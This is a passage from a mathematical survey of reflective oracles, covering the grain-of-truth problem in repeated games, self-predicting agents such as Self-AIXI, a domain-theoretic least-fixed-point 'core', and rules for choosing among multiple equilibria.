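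No reflective oracle is computable outright. If a program could calculate the oracle's answers to within 1/4, a machine could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite. The machine would not need to query the oracle, so its output would be certain, and the oracle's answer would have to be exactly 0 or 1. The calculation would be accurate enough to tell which, so the machine would make the oracle's answer wrong.

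Reflective oracles are also weaker than halting oracles. For a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 when the program halts, the oracle must answer yes at threshold 1/2 if the program halts, but can give any answer if it never does. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide halting correctly for every choice of reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles do contain the information, since an oracle could always answer no when the program never halts.

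### The grain-of-truth problem

The players so far know each other's programs. In a repeated game, a player might instead start with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies and learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually come close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Their theorem assumes that each player replies optimally to its beliefs and that its prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the others' actual strategies.

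It is hard to find a large class of strategies that meets this assumption. Leike and colleagues describe a small one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any prior over these strategies is another of them. If we add tit for tat, the best reply is no longer in the class. If we add that reply too, the other player has to consider it, which changes that player's best reply, and so on. A class that meets the assumption has to be a fixed point of this process.

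The best reply to a prior over all computable strategies is generally not computable, so it falls outside that class. The solution is to use the class of strategies computable by machines that take the history of the game as input and have access to a fixed reflective oracle. This class contains all computable strategies, a Bayesian mixture over its own members, and a best reply to that mixture.

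*It contains a mixture of its own members.* Give each strategy π in the class a positive weight w(π), with total weight at most one, and suppose that a program can approximate the weights from below. Leaving the other players' moves out of the notation, let π(h) be the probability that π produces the sequence of moves h. Define a machine Q that, after h, plays a with probability

Σ w(π) π(ha) / Q*(h),

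where the sum runs over all strategies and Q* is the oracle's completion of Q. Q can find Q*(h) by asking the oracle about itself on shorter histories. Completion only adds probability, so multiplying by Q*(h) gives

Q*(ha) ≥ Σ w(π) π(ha).

So Q* gives every history at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it. If the opponent's strategy has weight 1/1000, the probability it gives a history is never more than 1,000 times the probability Q* gives, however long the game runs, so the predictions of Q* must converge to the true probabilities.

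*It contains best replies to that mixture.* A player can estimate the expected value of each move but can't recognise an exact tie. The player chooses by asking the oracle a question like the one about E₁, and the oracle may randomise its answer if there is a tie.

Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the proof for games in which players repeat a known round, see all past moves and know their own payoffs. If every player starts with the mixture as its belief about each opponent and replies optimally, then with probability one, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing roughly as if they were tossing fair coins, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best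 reply.

This result is consistent with earlier impossibility theorems that seemed to exclude it. John Nachbar had proved that several natural requirements on a class of strategies conflict, and the oracle class violates one of them. Under this requirement, every randomised strategy must have a matching deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed probability. But the oracle class contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to determine which move the t-th machine is more likely to make, then makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes, in some round, a move that this strategy never makes in that round.

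Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players of matching pennies almost never face an exact tie between their two moves if a small random real number disturbs the payoffs, so they have no reason to randomise and do not learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow arbitrary real disturbances. They add that the oracle's treatment of machines that never halt shifts the mixture enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value. This answers the theorem, but it also means the oracle produces the tie by adjusting the players' beliefs.

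### Games and patterns that players know only in part

A Bayesian player in an unknown game may wrongly believe that an untested move leads to ruin, so it never tries the move and never discovers the mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which the player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in a computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each is within ε of its best reply tends to 1. The players need not know that the others exist, and limit-computable strategies suffice. Wyeth and colleagues reprove the result and state explicitly that the weights in the prior must sum to one. The guarantee covers only play from the current point onward, so a player that has already made an irreversible mistake can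 still satisfy it.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the same kind of mixture to pure prediction. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the one before, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's standard predictor, a simplicity-weighted mixture of semicomputable hypotheses, can fail to learn even the repetition, and Kusum proves that the reflective version learns it.

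The theorem covers any computable rule that gives an interval for the probability of the next bit after each history. The proof constructs a rival that moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest point of the interval. The rival can compute its forecasts with the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and the mixture limits its total advantage. If d is the distance from a forecast to the interval, the expected sum of d² over all forecasts is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 from the interval would be at most about 3,466 over an infinite sequence.

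### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, weights all computable environments by their simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include environments that contain other AIXIs. It also treats its own decisions as coming from outside the world it models. A variant called Self-AIXI uses a mixture over policies to predict its own future actions, and at each step it picks the best action given that prediction. Its inventors assumed that the class of policies in the mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this holds for the reflective-oracle class. The claim that Self-AIXI comes to plan as well as AIXI needs a further condition, which they say nobody has verified for any class.

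*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's own choices are therefore evidence about the rest of the world, including any agents that resemble it. Following evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the action whose expected outcome is best, given that it takes that action. It can therefore cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

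The paper's main convergence theorem assumes that each agent's mixture contains a grain of truth and gives every history a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. This conclusion is weak because, as the paper also proves, any combination of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for suitable beliefs. This is possible because an agent may hold false beliefs about actions it never takes.

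Whether agents cooperate therefore depends on their priors. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary Bayesian agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and give weight α to an environment that always copies their move. Let m be the probability, under the rest of the prior, that an opponent keeps defecting for as long as both do. The agents settle on cooperation if α is above m/(1 + m) and on defection if it is below. For m = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. Embedded agents can also settle on cooperation by believing that the opponent is probably a copy of them. Meulemans and colleagues consider that belief easier to justify, since a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

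To meet the grain-of-truth assumption, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes and propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about only one predictor, a mixture over all machines that use the oracle. Machines that never halt contribute nothing to the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all agents must share one prior, and each machine must fix a limit on its oracle calls before producing each bit. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists but leave open whether it is unique for a given prior.

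### The choice of equilibrium

Suppose two players both win if their moves match. E₁ then copies A₂ and E₂ copies A₁, so the players can both play Heads, both play Tails, or both toss fair coins. Each outcome comes from some reflective oracle. With an oracle that selects Heads, the players match every time, but this coordination comes from the oracle, because nothing in the programs or payoffs favours Heads.

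If each player had a different oracle, the theorems would not apply. A player whose oracle selects Heads and one whose oracle selects Tails would each be certain of matching but would never match, whereas two players tossing separate coins would match half the time.

Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" and that it is hard to see how to justify assuming that all players share the oracle. They suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to defend when an agent uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

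The objection does not affect the theorems, which hold for every reflective oracle. They show that players reach some equilibrium, and an analyst who needs only this result can ignore which oracle the players use. But the theorems do not determine which equilibrium real agents would reach. Learning helps only partly, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria, and the oracle affects both the players' priors and their choices at ties.

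Computing the oracle in the limit doesn't remove the arbitrariness either. If the truth-teller's question is first in the list, a search that tries small answers first settles on 0, and one that tries large answers first settles on 1. Two players who run the same search in the same order get the same oracle, but only because they have already agreed on a convention.

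## How reflective oracles extend the least fixed point

The reflective conditions determine some of an oracle's answers but not others, and domain theory can separate the two. If an oracle may leave some questions unanswered, the answers that can be established step by step form the least fixed point of a Scott-continuous map. A reflective oracle gives those same answers and also answers the remaining questions. The derivation uses only the definitions.

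### Oracles that may stay silent

A *partial oracle* x assigns to each question (M, p) a valuation on {yes, no}, a pair of probabilities that add up to at most one. A machine that queries (M, p) gets each answer with its assigned probability, and otherwise waits forever. One partial oracle lies below another if its valuation lies below the other's at every question. The least partial oracle, ⊥, assigns probability zero to both answers at every question. The maximal ones are the *total* oracles, whose two probabilities always add up to one.

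Let aₓ(M) and bₓ(M) be the probabilities that M outputs 1 and 0 when it uses x. Define F(x) as the partial oracle that responds to (M, p) as follows:

- it answers yes with certainty if aₓ(M) > p;
- it answers no with certainty if bₓ(M) > 1 − p;
- otherwise it stays silent.

The first two conditions cannot both hold, because aₓ(M) + bₓ(M) is at most one.

**Claim.** F is Scott-continuous. A total oracle x meets the two reflective conditions exactly when F(x) ≤ x. The least fixed point of F lies below every such oracle.

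*Proof.* In T steps, M can make only finitely many oracle queries. The probability that it outputs 1 within T steps is a sum over finitely many possible runs, and each term is a product of coin probabilities and entries of x. Such sums preserve order and least upper bounds of directed sets. aₓ(M) is the least upper bound of these sums over all T, so it preserves them too. If x is the least upper bound of a directed family and aₓ(M) exceeds p, then the corresponding probability for some member y of the family already exceeds p. The same holds for bₓ(M), so every answer in F(x) already appears in F(y) for some member y.

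Now let x be total. If aₓ(M) > p, then F(x) answers yes with certainty. This answer is maximal in the order, so F(x) ≤ x holds at this question only if x also answers yes with certainty. The same argument applies when F(x) answers no with certainty. Where F(x) gives no answer, the inequality places no requirement on x. For total x, F(x) ≤ x is therefore equivalent to the reflective conditions.

Finally, ⊥ ≤ x, and if Fⁿ(⊥) ≤ x then Fⁿ⁺¹(⊥) ≤ F(x) ≤ x. So x lies above the whole chain and therefore above its least upper bound. ∎

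These are the conditions in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The strict oracles, which have a single cutoff for each machine, are among the total x with F(x) ≤ x.

We call the least fixed point of F the *core*. Its first stage answers questions about machines that don't need the oracle, its second stage adds answers about machines that need only those first answers, and so on. For a machine that outputs a fair coin toss, the core answers yes for every p below 1/2, no for every p above it, and gives no answer at exactly 1/2. An ordinary program can list all the core's answers by running every machine in parallel and supplying them with the answers found so far. But no program can decide which questions the core leaves unanswered, since that would solve the halting problem.

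How much the core contains depends on how the machines are written. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, player A₁ defects if the oracle answers yes about the machine E₁. But E₁ runs A₂, which asks about E₂, which runs A₁. The core therefore contains no answers about any of them, even though defecting is better whatever the other player does. Suppose we rewrite E₁ so that, without running A₂, it outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3. Otherwise it runs A₂, and outputs 1 if A₂ cooperates and 0 if it defects. Its output probabilities are the same as before whenever A₂ makes a move, but now the first stage of the core contains the answer yes, so A₁ defects. If only one player has a dominant move, that player's answer appears at the first stage and the other player's best reply at the second, provided E₂ is written in the same way. This kind of rewriting doesn't help in matching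 pennies.

### Where the core is silent

Each of the following machines asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2.

| What the machine does | Core | Fixed points of F | Probability of yes in a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 whatever the answer | Silent | Silent, yes | 1 |
| Asks twice, outputs 1 if the answers agree and 0 if not | Silent | Silent, yes | 1/2 or 1 |
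| Truth-teller, outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if not | Silent | Silent, yes, no | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Liar, outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if not | Silent | Silent | 1/2 |

The core gives no answer about any of the four machines because each one needs an answer about itself before it can continue. All reflective oracles agree on the first machine and the liar, so they share more than the core.

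The liar also shows why the condition is F(x) ≤ x instead of F(x) = x. F(x) contains only certain answers, and neither certain answer is correct for the liar, so no total oracle is a fixed point of F. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the liar is exactly at the threshold, so F(x) has no answer for it. Having no answer is below a coin toss in the ordering, so the inequality holds for this query.

Saul Kripke's theory of truth, from *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), has a similar structure and allows some sentences to have no truth value. Each step uses a partial list of true and false sentences to evaluate sentences that mention truth, which produces a new list. The fixed points of this step are the possible interpretations of the word "true". Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. As the logician Melvin Fitting explains, the sentence "this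 sentence is false" has no truth value in any fixed point, while "this sentence is true" is true in some, false in some and without a value in others. The liar and truth-teller machines behave in the same way under F. Only the reflective oracle gives the liar a probability.

Kripke's process can continue beyond the limit of its finite stages, because a sentence such as "every sentence on this infinite list is true" may become true only after infinitely many others have. Iterating F reaches the least fixed point by the limit of its finite stages, because a machine that halts has made only finitely many queries.

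Kripke's theory also suggests keeping more than the least fixed point. A fixed point is *intrinsic* if it is compatible with every other fixed point, and there is a largest intrinsic fixed point. For F, this fixed point answers yes for the first two machines in the table, since no fixed point answers no, and gives no answer for the truth-teller. But a reflective oracle may answer the second machine's question by flipping a fair coin, so even an answer that no fixed point contradicts need not appear in every reflective oracle.

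*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends Kripke's approach to sentences about their own probabilities and gives some of these sentences only a range of values. The core also gives ranges. Suppose a machine outputs 1 outright with probability 0.3, outputs 0 outright with probability 0.2, and otherwise acts as a truth-teller about itself. The core places its probability of outputting 1 between 0.3 and 0.8. Reflective oracles allow only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in that range.

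### Filling in the rest

Scott continuity, which produces the core, is also what Kakutani's theorem needs to produce a total solution.

**Claim.** Suppose that π is a partial oracle with π ≤ F(π). Then some total oracle x above π satisfies F(x) ≤ x.

*Proof.* Let K be the set of total oracles above π, which is non-empty, convex and compact. For each x in K, let H(x) be the set of total oracles above F(x). This set is non-empty because each entry of F(x) has total mass at most one and we can distribute any missing mass. It is also convex, and it lies inside K because F(x) ≥ F(π) ≥ π.

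To see that H has a closed graph, let xₙ converge to x and yₙ converge to y, with yₙ ≥ F(xₙ). If F(x) gives an answer, some finite number of steps already pushes the relevant output probability above its threshold. That probability depends continuously on finitely many entries of x, so F(xₙ) gives the same answer from some n on, and so does yₙ. Hence y ≥ F(x). By Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem, some x belongs to H(x), which means that F(x) ≤ x. ∎

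When π = ⊥, this shows that total solutions exist. When π is a fixed point of F, it shows that we can complete π to a total solution. Adding a cutoff for each machine, as in the earlier existence proof, gives the same result for strict oracles.

Fitting proves that, for an order-preserving map on a suitable partial order, every element that lies above its own image has a largest fixed point below it. Partial oracles form such an order, so every reflective oracle contains a largest set of answers that support each other completely. If the oracle answers yes to the truth-teller, that answer belongs to the set because it makes the truth-teller output 1, whereas an answer chosen by coin toss has no such support.

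Stiennon's weakened equations, c ≥ a(d) and d ≥ b(c) with c and d maximal, have the same form, and Stiennon suggested that Kakutani's theorem might solve them. The proof above solves them for Scott-continuous agents with finitely many moves. At higher orders, beliefs are distributions over an infinite domain, whose maximal elements need not form a compact set. The proof therefore does not apply directly.

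The limit-computable search for an oracle also builds a chain of partial oracles, because at each level it gives each answer with slightly less than the guessed probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that the output probabilities never fall from one level to the next. The chain that leads to the core also only rises, but it contains no guesses, so it never has to backtrack.

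How an oracle completes a machine depends on the machine's code as well as its behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle may complete two machines differently even if they have the same output probabilities. So two programs that both run forever can have different cutoffs, although domain theory gives them the same meaning.

### Two ways round the diagonal argument

Little published work connects domain theory with reflective oracles, and none appears to derive the oracles from a map like F. The closest is a post by Sam Eisenstat (2017), *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. Eisenstat starts from Kurt Gödel's remark that it is "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal argument does not rule out a universal computer. Partial functions make such a computer possible. Eisenstat treats reflective oracles as a second such miracle, since they keep every function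 total.

Eisenstat's main lemma converts any oracle machine M, which may run forever, into one that halts with probability one and outputs 0 and 1 each at least as often as M does. In the terms used here, the new machine's valuation is a total one above the old. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats these steps:

1. ask the oracle whether M's probability of outputting 1 is above the midpoint of the current interval;
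2. toss a fair coin;
3. on heads, output 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no;
4. on tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was yes and the lower half if it was no, and start again.

If M's cutoff is 0.7, the oracle's answers are yes at 0.5, no at 0.75, yes at 0.625 and yes at 0.6875. The machine therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., the binary expansion of 0.7. It makes two oracle queries on average.

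A single oracle machine can therefore reproduce the output distribution of every machine that uses the same oracle and always outputs 0 or 1. Let f(i)(n) be the probability that this machine outputs 1 when it imitates machine i on input n. Lawvere's argument then gives a fixed point for any continuous map h on [0, 1] that the oracle machines can compute. Let g(n) = h(f(n)(n)). Some machine i computes g, so f(i)(i) = g(i), which gives g(i) = h(g(i)). The same argument works for several coordinates at once, which recovers Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point. As Eisenstat says, this proof is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. But it does show that anyone with a reflective oracle can compute such fixed points.

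Eisenstat expected that a suitable Cartesian closed category, something like the *effective topos*, would contain the oracle-computable functions as its maps, but left this for future work. Such a category would play the role for these functions that dcpos play for partial functions.

### Why the choice cannot be continuous

The earlier result about mutual copiers showed that any Scott-continuous choice of fixed point must assign the zero valuation to the identity map, as the least fixed point does. Replacing the information order with ordinary distance does not help if the chosen solution must be a definite probability.

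**Claim.** No continuous rule assigns to every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself one of its fixed points.

*Proof.* Let gₜ(p) be p + t, replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above one. If t > 0, every point below 1 moves up, so the only fixed point is 1. If t < 0, the only fixed point is 0. As t approaches 0 from either side, gₜ approaches the identity, since the two never differ by more than |t|. A continuous rule would therefore have to assign both 1 and 0 to the identity. ∎

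The least fixed point also changes abruptly near the identity. For a grounded copier that plays Heads outright with probability ε, the least fixed point gives Heads probability 1 for every positive ε and has zero mass at ε = 0. This change only removes information, whereas a definite choice has to replace one answer with another that contradicts it.

A program that has to find a fixed point from increasingly accurate approximations to t faces the same difficulty. If the approximations stay close to 0 for long enough, the program must output an estimate, say one accurate to within 1/4, after reading only finitely many of them. At that point t could still be slightly positive or slightly negative. One case requires an estimate within 1/4 of 0 and the other requires one within 1/4 of 1, so no estimate is accurate enough in both cases.

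Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) explain in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* that, from dimension two upwards, some computable maps have no computable fixed point. Together with Eisenstat's argument, this gives another proof that no reflective oracle is computable. Brattka and colleagues also show that limiting how much a map can stretch distances doesn't make finding a fixed point easier if the limit is above 1.

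The main theorem of Brattka and colleagues locates the difficulty in choosing a fixed point. For a computable map g, a program can list small regions in which g(p) never equals p, and in the limit these cover everything except the fixed points. The list fully determines the set of fixed points, but only by describing what lies outside it. They prove that finding a fixed point is exactly as hard as finding a point in a non-empty connected closed set described in this way. In dimension two and above, it is also as hard as finding an infinite path through an infinite binary tree. Finding a limit-computable oracle is the same kind of search.

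### Rules for choosing a solution

Researchers have proposed several rules for cases with more than one solution. The table compares them on maps with finitely many probabilities. Its last column applies them to two players who copy each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both cooperate with the same probability p. With the payoffs used earlier, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p².

| Rule | Does it give a result? | Is it continuous? | Can a program compute it from the map? | Two copiers |
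|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least fixed point | Yes | In the information order | From below | Neither moves |
| Arbitrary choice | Yes | No | No | Any p |
| Maximum entropy | Yes, but with possible ties | No | No | p = 1/2, payoff 2.25 |
| Pareto optimality | Yes, but with possible ties | No | No | p = 1, payoff 3 |
| Worst case over solutions | Yes, as a payoff | It can drop suddenly in the limit but not rise | From below | Guaranteed payoff 1 |
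| Whole set of solutions | Yes | It can grow suddenly in the limit but not shrink | By listing what it excludes | Every p |

A reflective oracle contains one complete solution, which all players must share. The choice of solution is arbitrary, but it can be made less so by listing the unknown probabilities and making the first as small as possible, then the second, and so on. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this rule to assign probabilities to logical sentences. The minimum exists because the set of solutions is compact, but the result depends on the order of the list and on which outcome counts as 1. Restricting the questions can make an oracle computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes such oracles, which answer only questions about machines with short running times.

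The commenter on Stiennon's post suggested choosing the solution with the highest entropy. For a map from outcomes to distributions, the distributions left unchanged form a convex set, so exactly one of them has the highest entropy. When a program runs several simulations, the solutions need not form a convex set, and there can be ties. For example, if the only solutions are the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, they have equal entropy. For a whole oracle, the entropies of infinitely many answers may add up to infinity, so the rule would also need weights. The rule can also lead to poor play. If two players both win by making the same choice, it selects the equilibrium in which each tosses a separate coin, because the other two equilibria have no randomness. The players then fail to match half the time.

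A solution is *Pareto-optimal* if no other solution makes some player better off without making another worse off. *Cooperative Oracles* applies this to players who each have a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited. Each set must consist of the points where some map that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem fixes that player's own strategy. The theorem then guarantees that the sets overlap, and the overlap is compact. Maximising the first player's payoff over the overlap, then the second's among the points that remain, and so on, gives a Pareto-optimal solution.

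In one example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also accepts less for itself, but for every unit it loses, the most it will let the other get falls by 0.1. The only Pareto-optimal outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30, which gives each about 0.77. If both always cooperated, each would get 1, so their disagreement about fairness lowers their payoffs but does not end cooperation.

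The rule doesn't always select one outcome. If one player cooperates unconditionally and the other objects only to being exploited, every probability of cooperation by the second player is Pareto optimal. *Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure for producing a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game with finitely many players and moves. The rule is harder to extend to an entire oracle. For every machine with a payoff function, another has the opposite payoff function. Any change that helps one therefore hurts the other, so every oracle is Pareto optimal. The proposed remedy is to consider, for each computation, only the machines it refers to directly or indirectly.

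Stiennon's procedure guarantees each player the lowest payoff over all solutions. A limit of solutions to nearby equations also solves the limiting equation, so bad solutions can appear at the limit but cannot disappear there if they exist arbitrarily close to it. The guarantee can therefore jump down at the limit but not up. If the payoff is p, for example, the guarantee for gₜ is 1 for every positive t and 0 at t = 0. A program can confirm that the guarantee exceeds a number r by checking that no point with a payoff of r or less is a fixed point. Different players' guarantees need not come from the same outcome. In Chicken, each driver's worst equilibrium is to swerve while the other goes straight, which cannot happen to both drivers at once.

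Keeping the whole set of solutions avoids having to choose one, and it can be more informative than narrowing an interval by applying a map repeatedly. For the map 1 − p, the interval never shrinks from [0, 1], while the only solution is 1/2. The set must record the players' probabilities jointly, because two players who copy each other can cooperate with any probability as long as it is the same for both.

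The set of possible behaviours need not be convex. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example in which player A tosses a fair coin and player B asks the oracle about A at threshold 1/2. B plays move 3 if the answer is no. If it is yes, B asks again, then plays move 1 on a second yes and move 2 on a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, B plays the three moves with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. Setting x = 1/2 gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and x = 1 gives (1, 0, 0). No oracle produces the even mixture of these two, (0.625, 0.125, 0.25), because the first probability would require x ≈ 0.79 and the third x = 0.75. Replacing the set with the smallest convex set containing it would add behaviour that no oracle can produce.

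Heitzig's rule gives a smaller set, which depends sharply on the starting point f(∅). In the startup example, where the unstable threshold is 0.8, and under the assumptions that make the smallest answer an interval, a starting point of 0.79 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while 0.81 gives the interval from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig considers and rejects an interval that runs to the nearest stable value instead. This interval would jump halfway between the stable values 0.1 and 0.9, where nothing about the readers' reactions changes, and announcing this interval could push events towards the other stable value.
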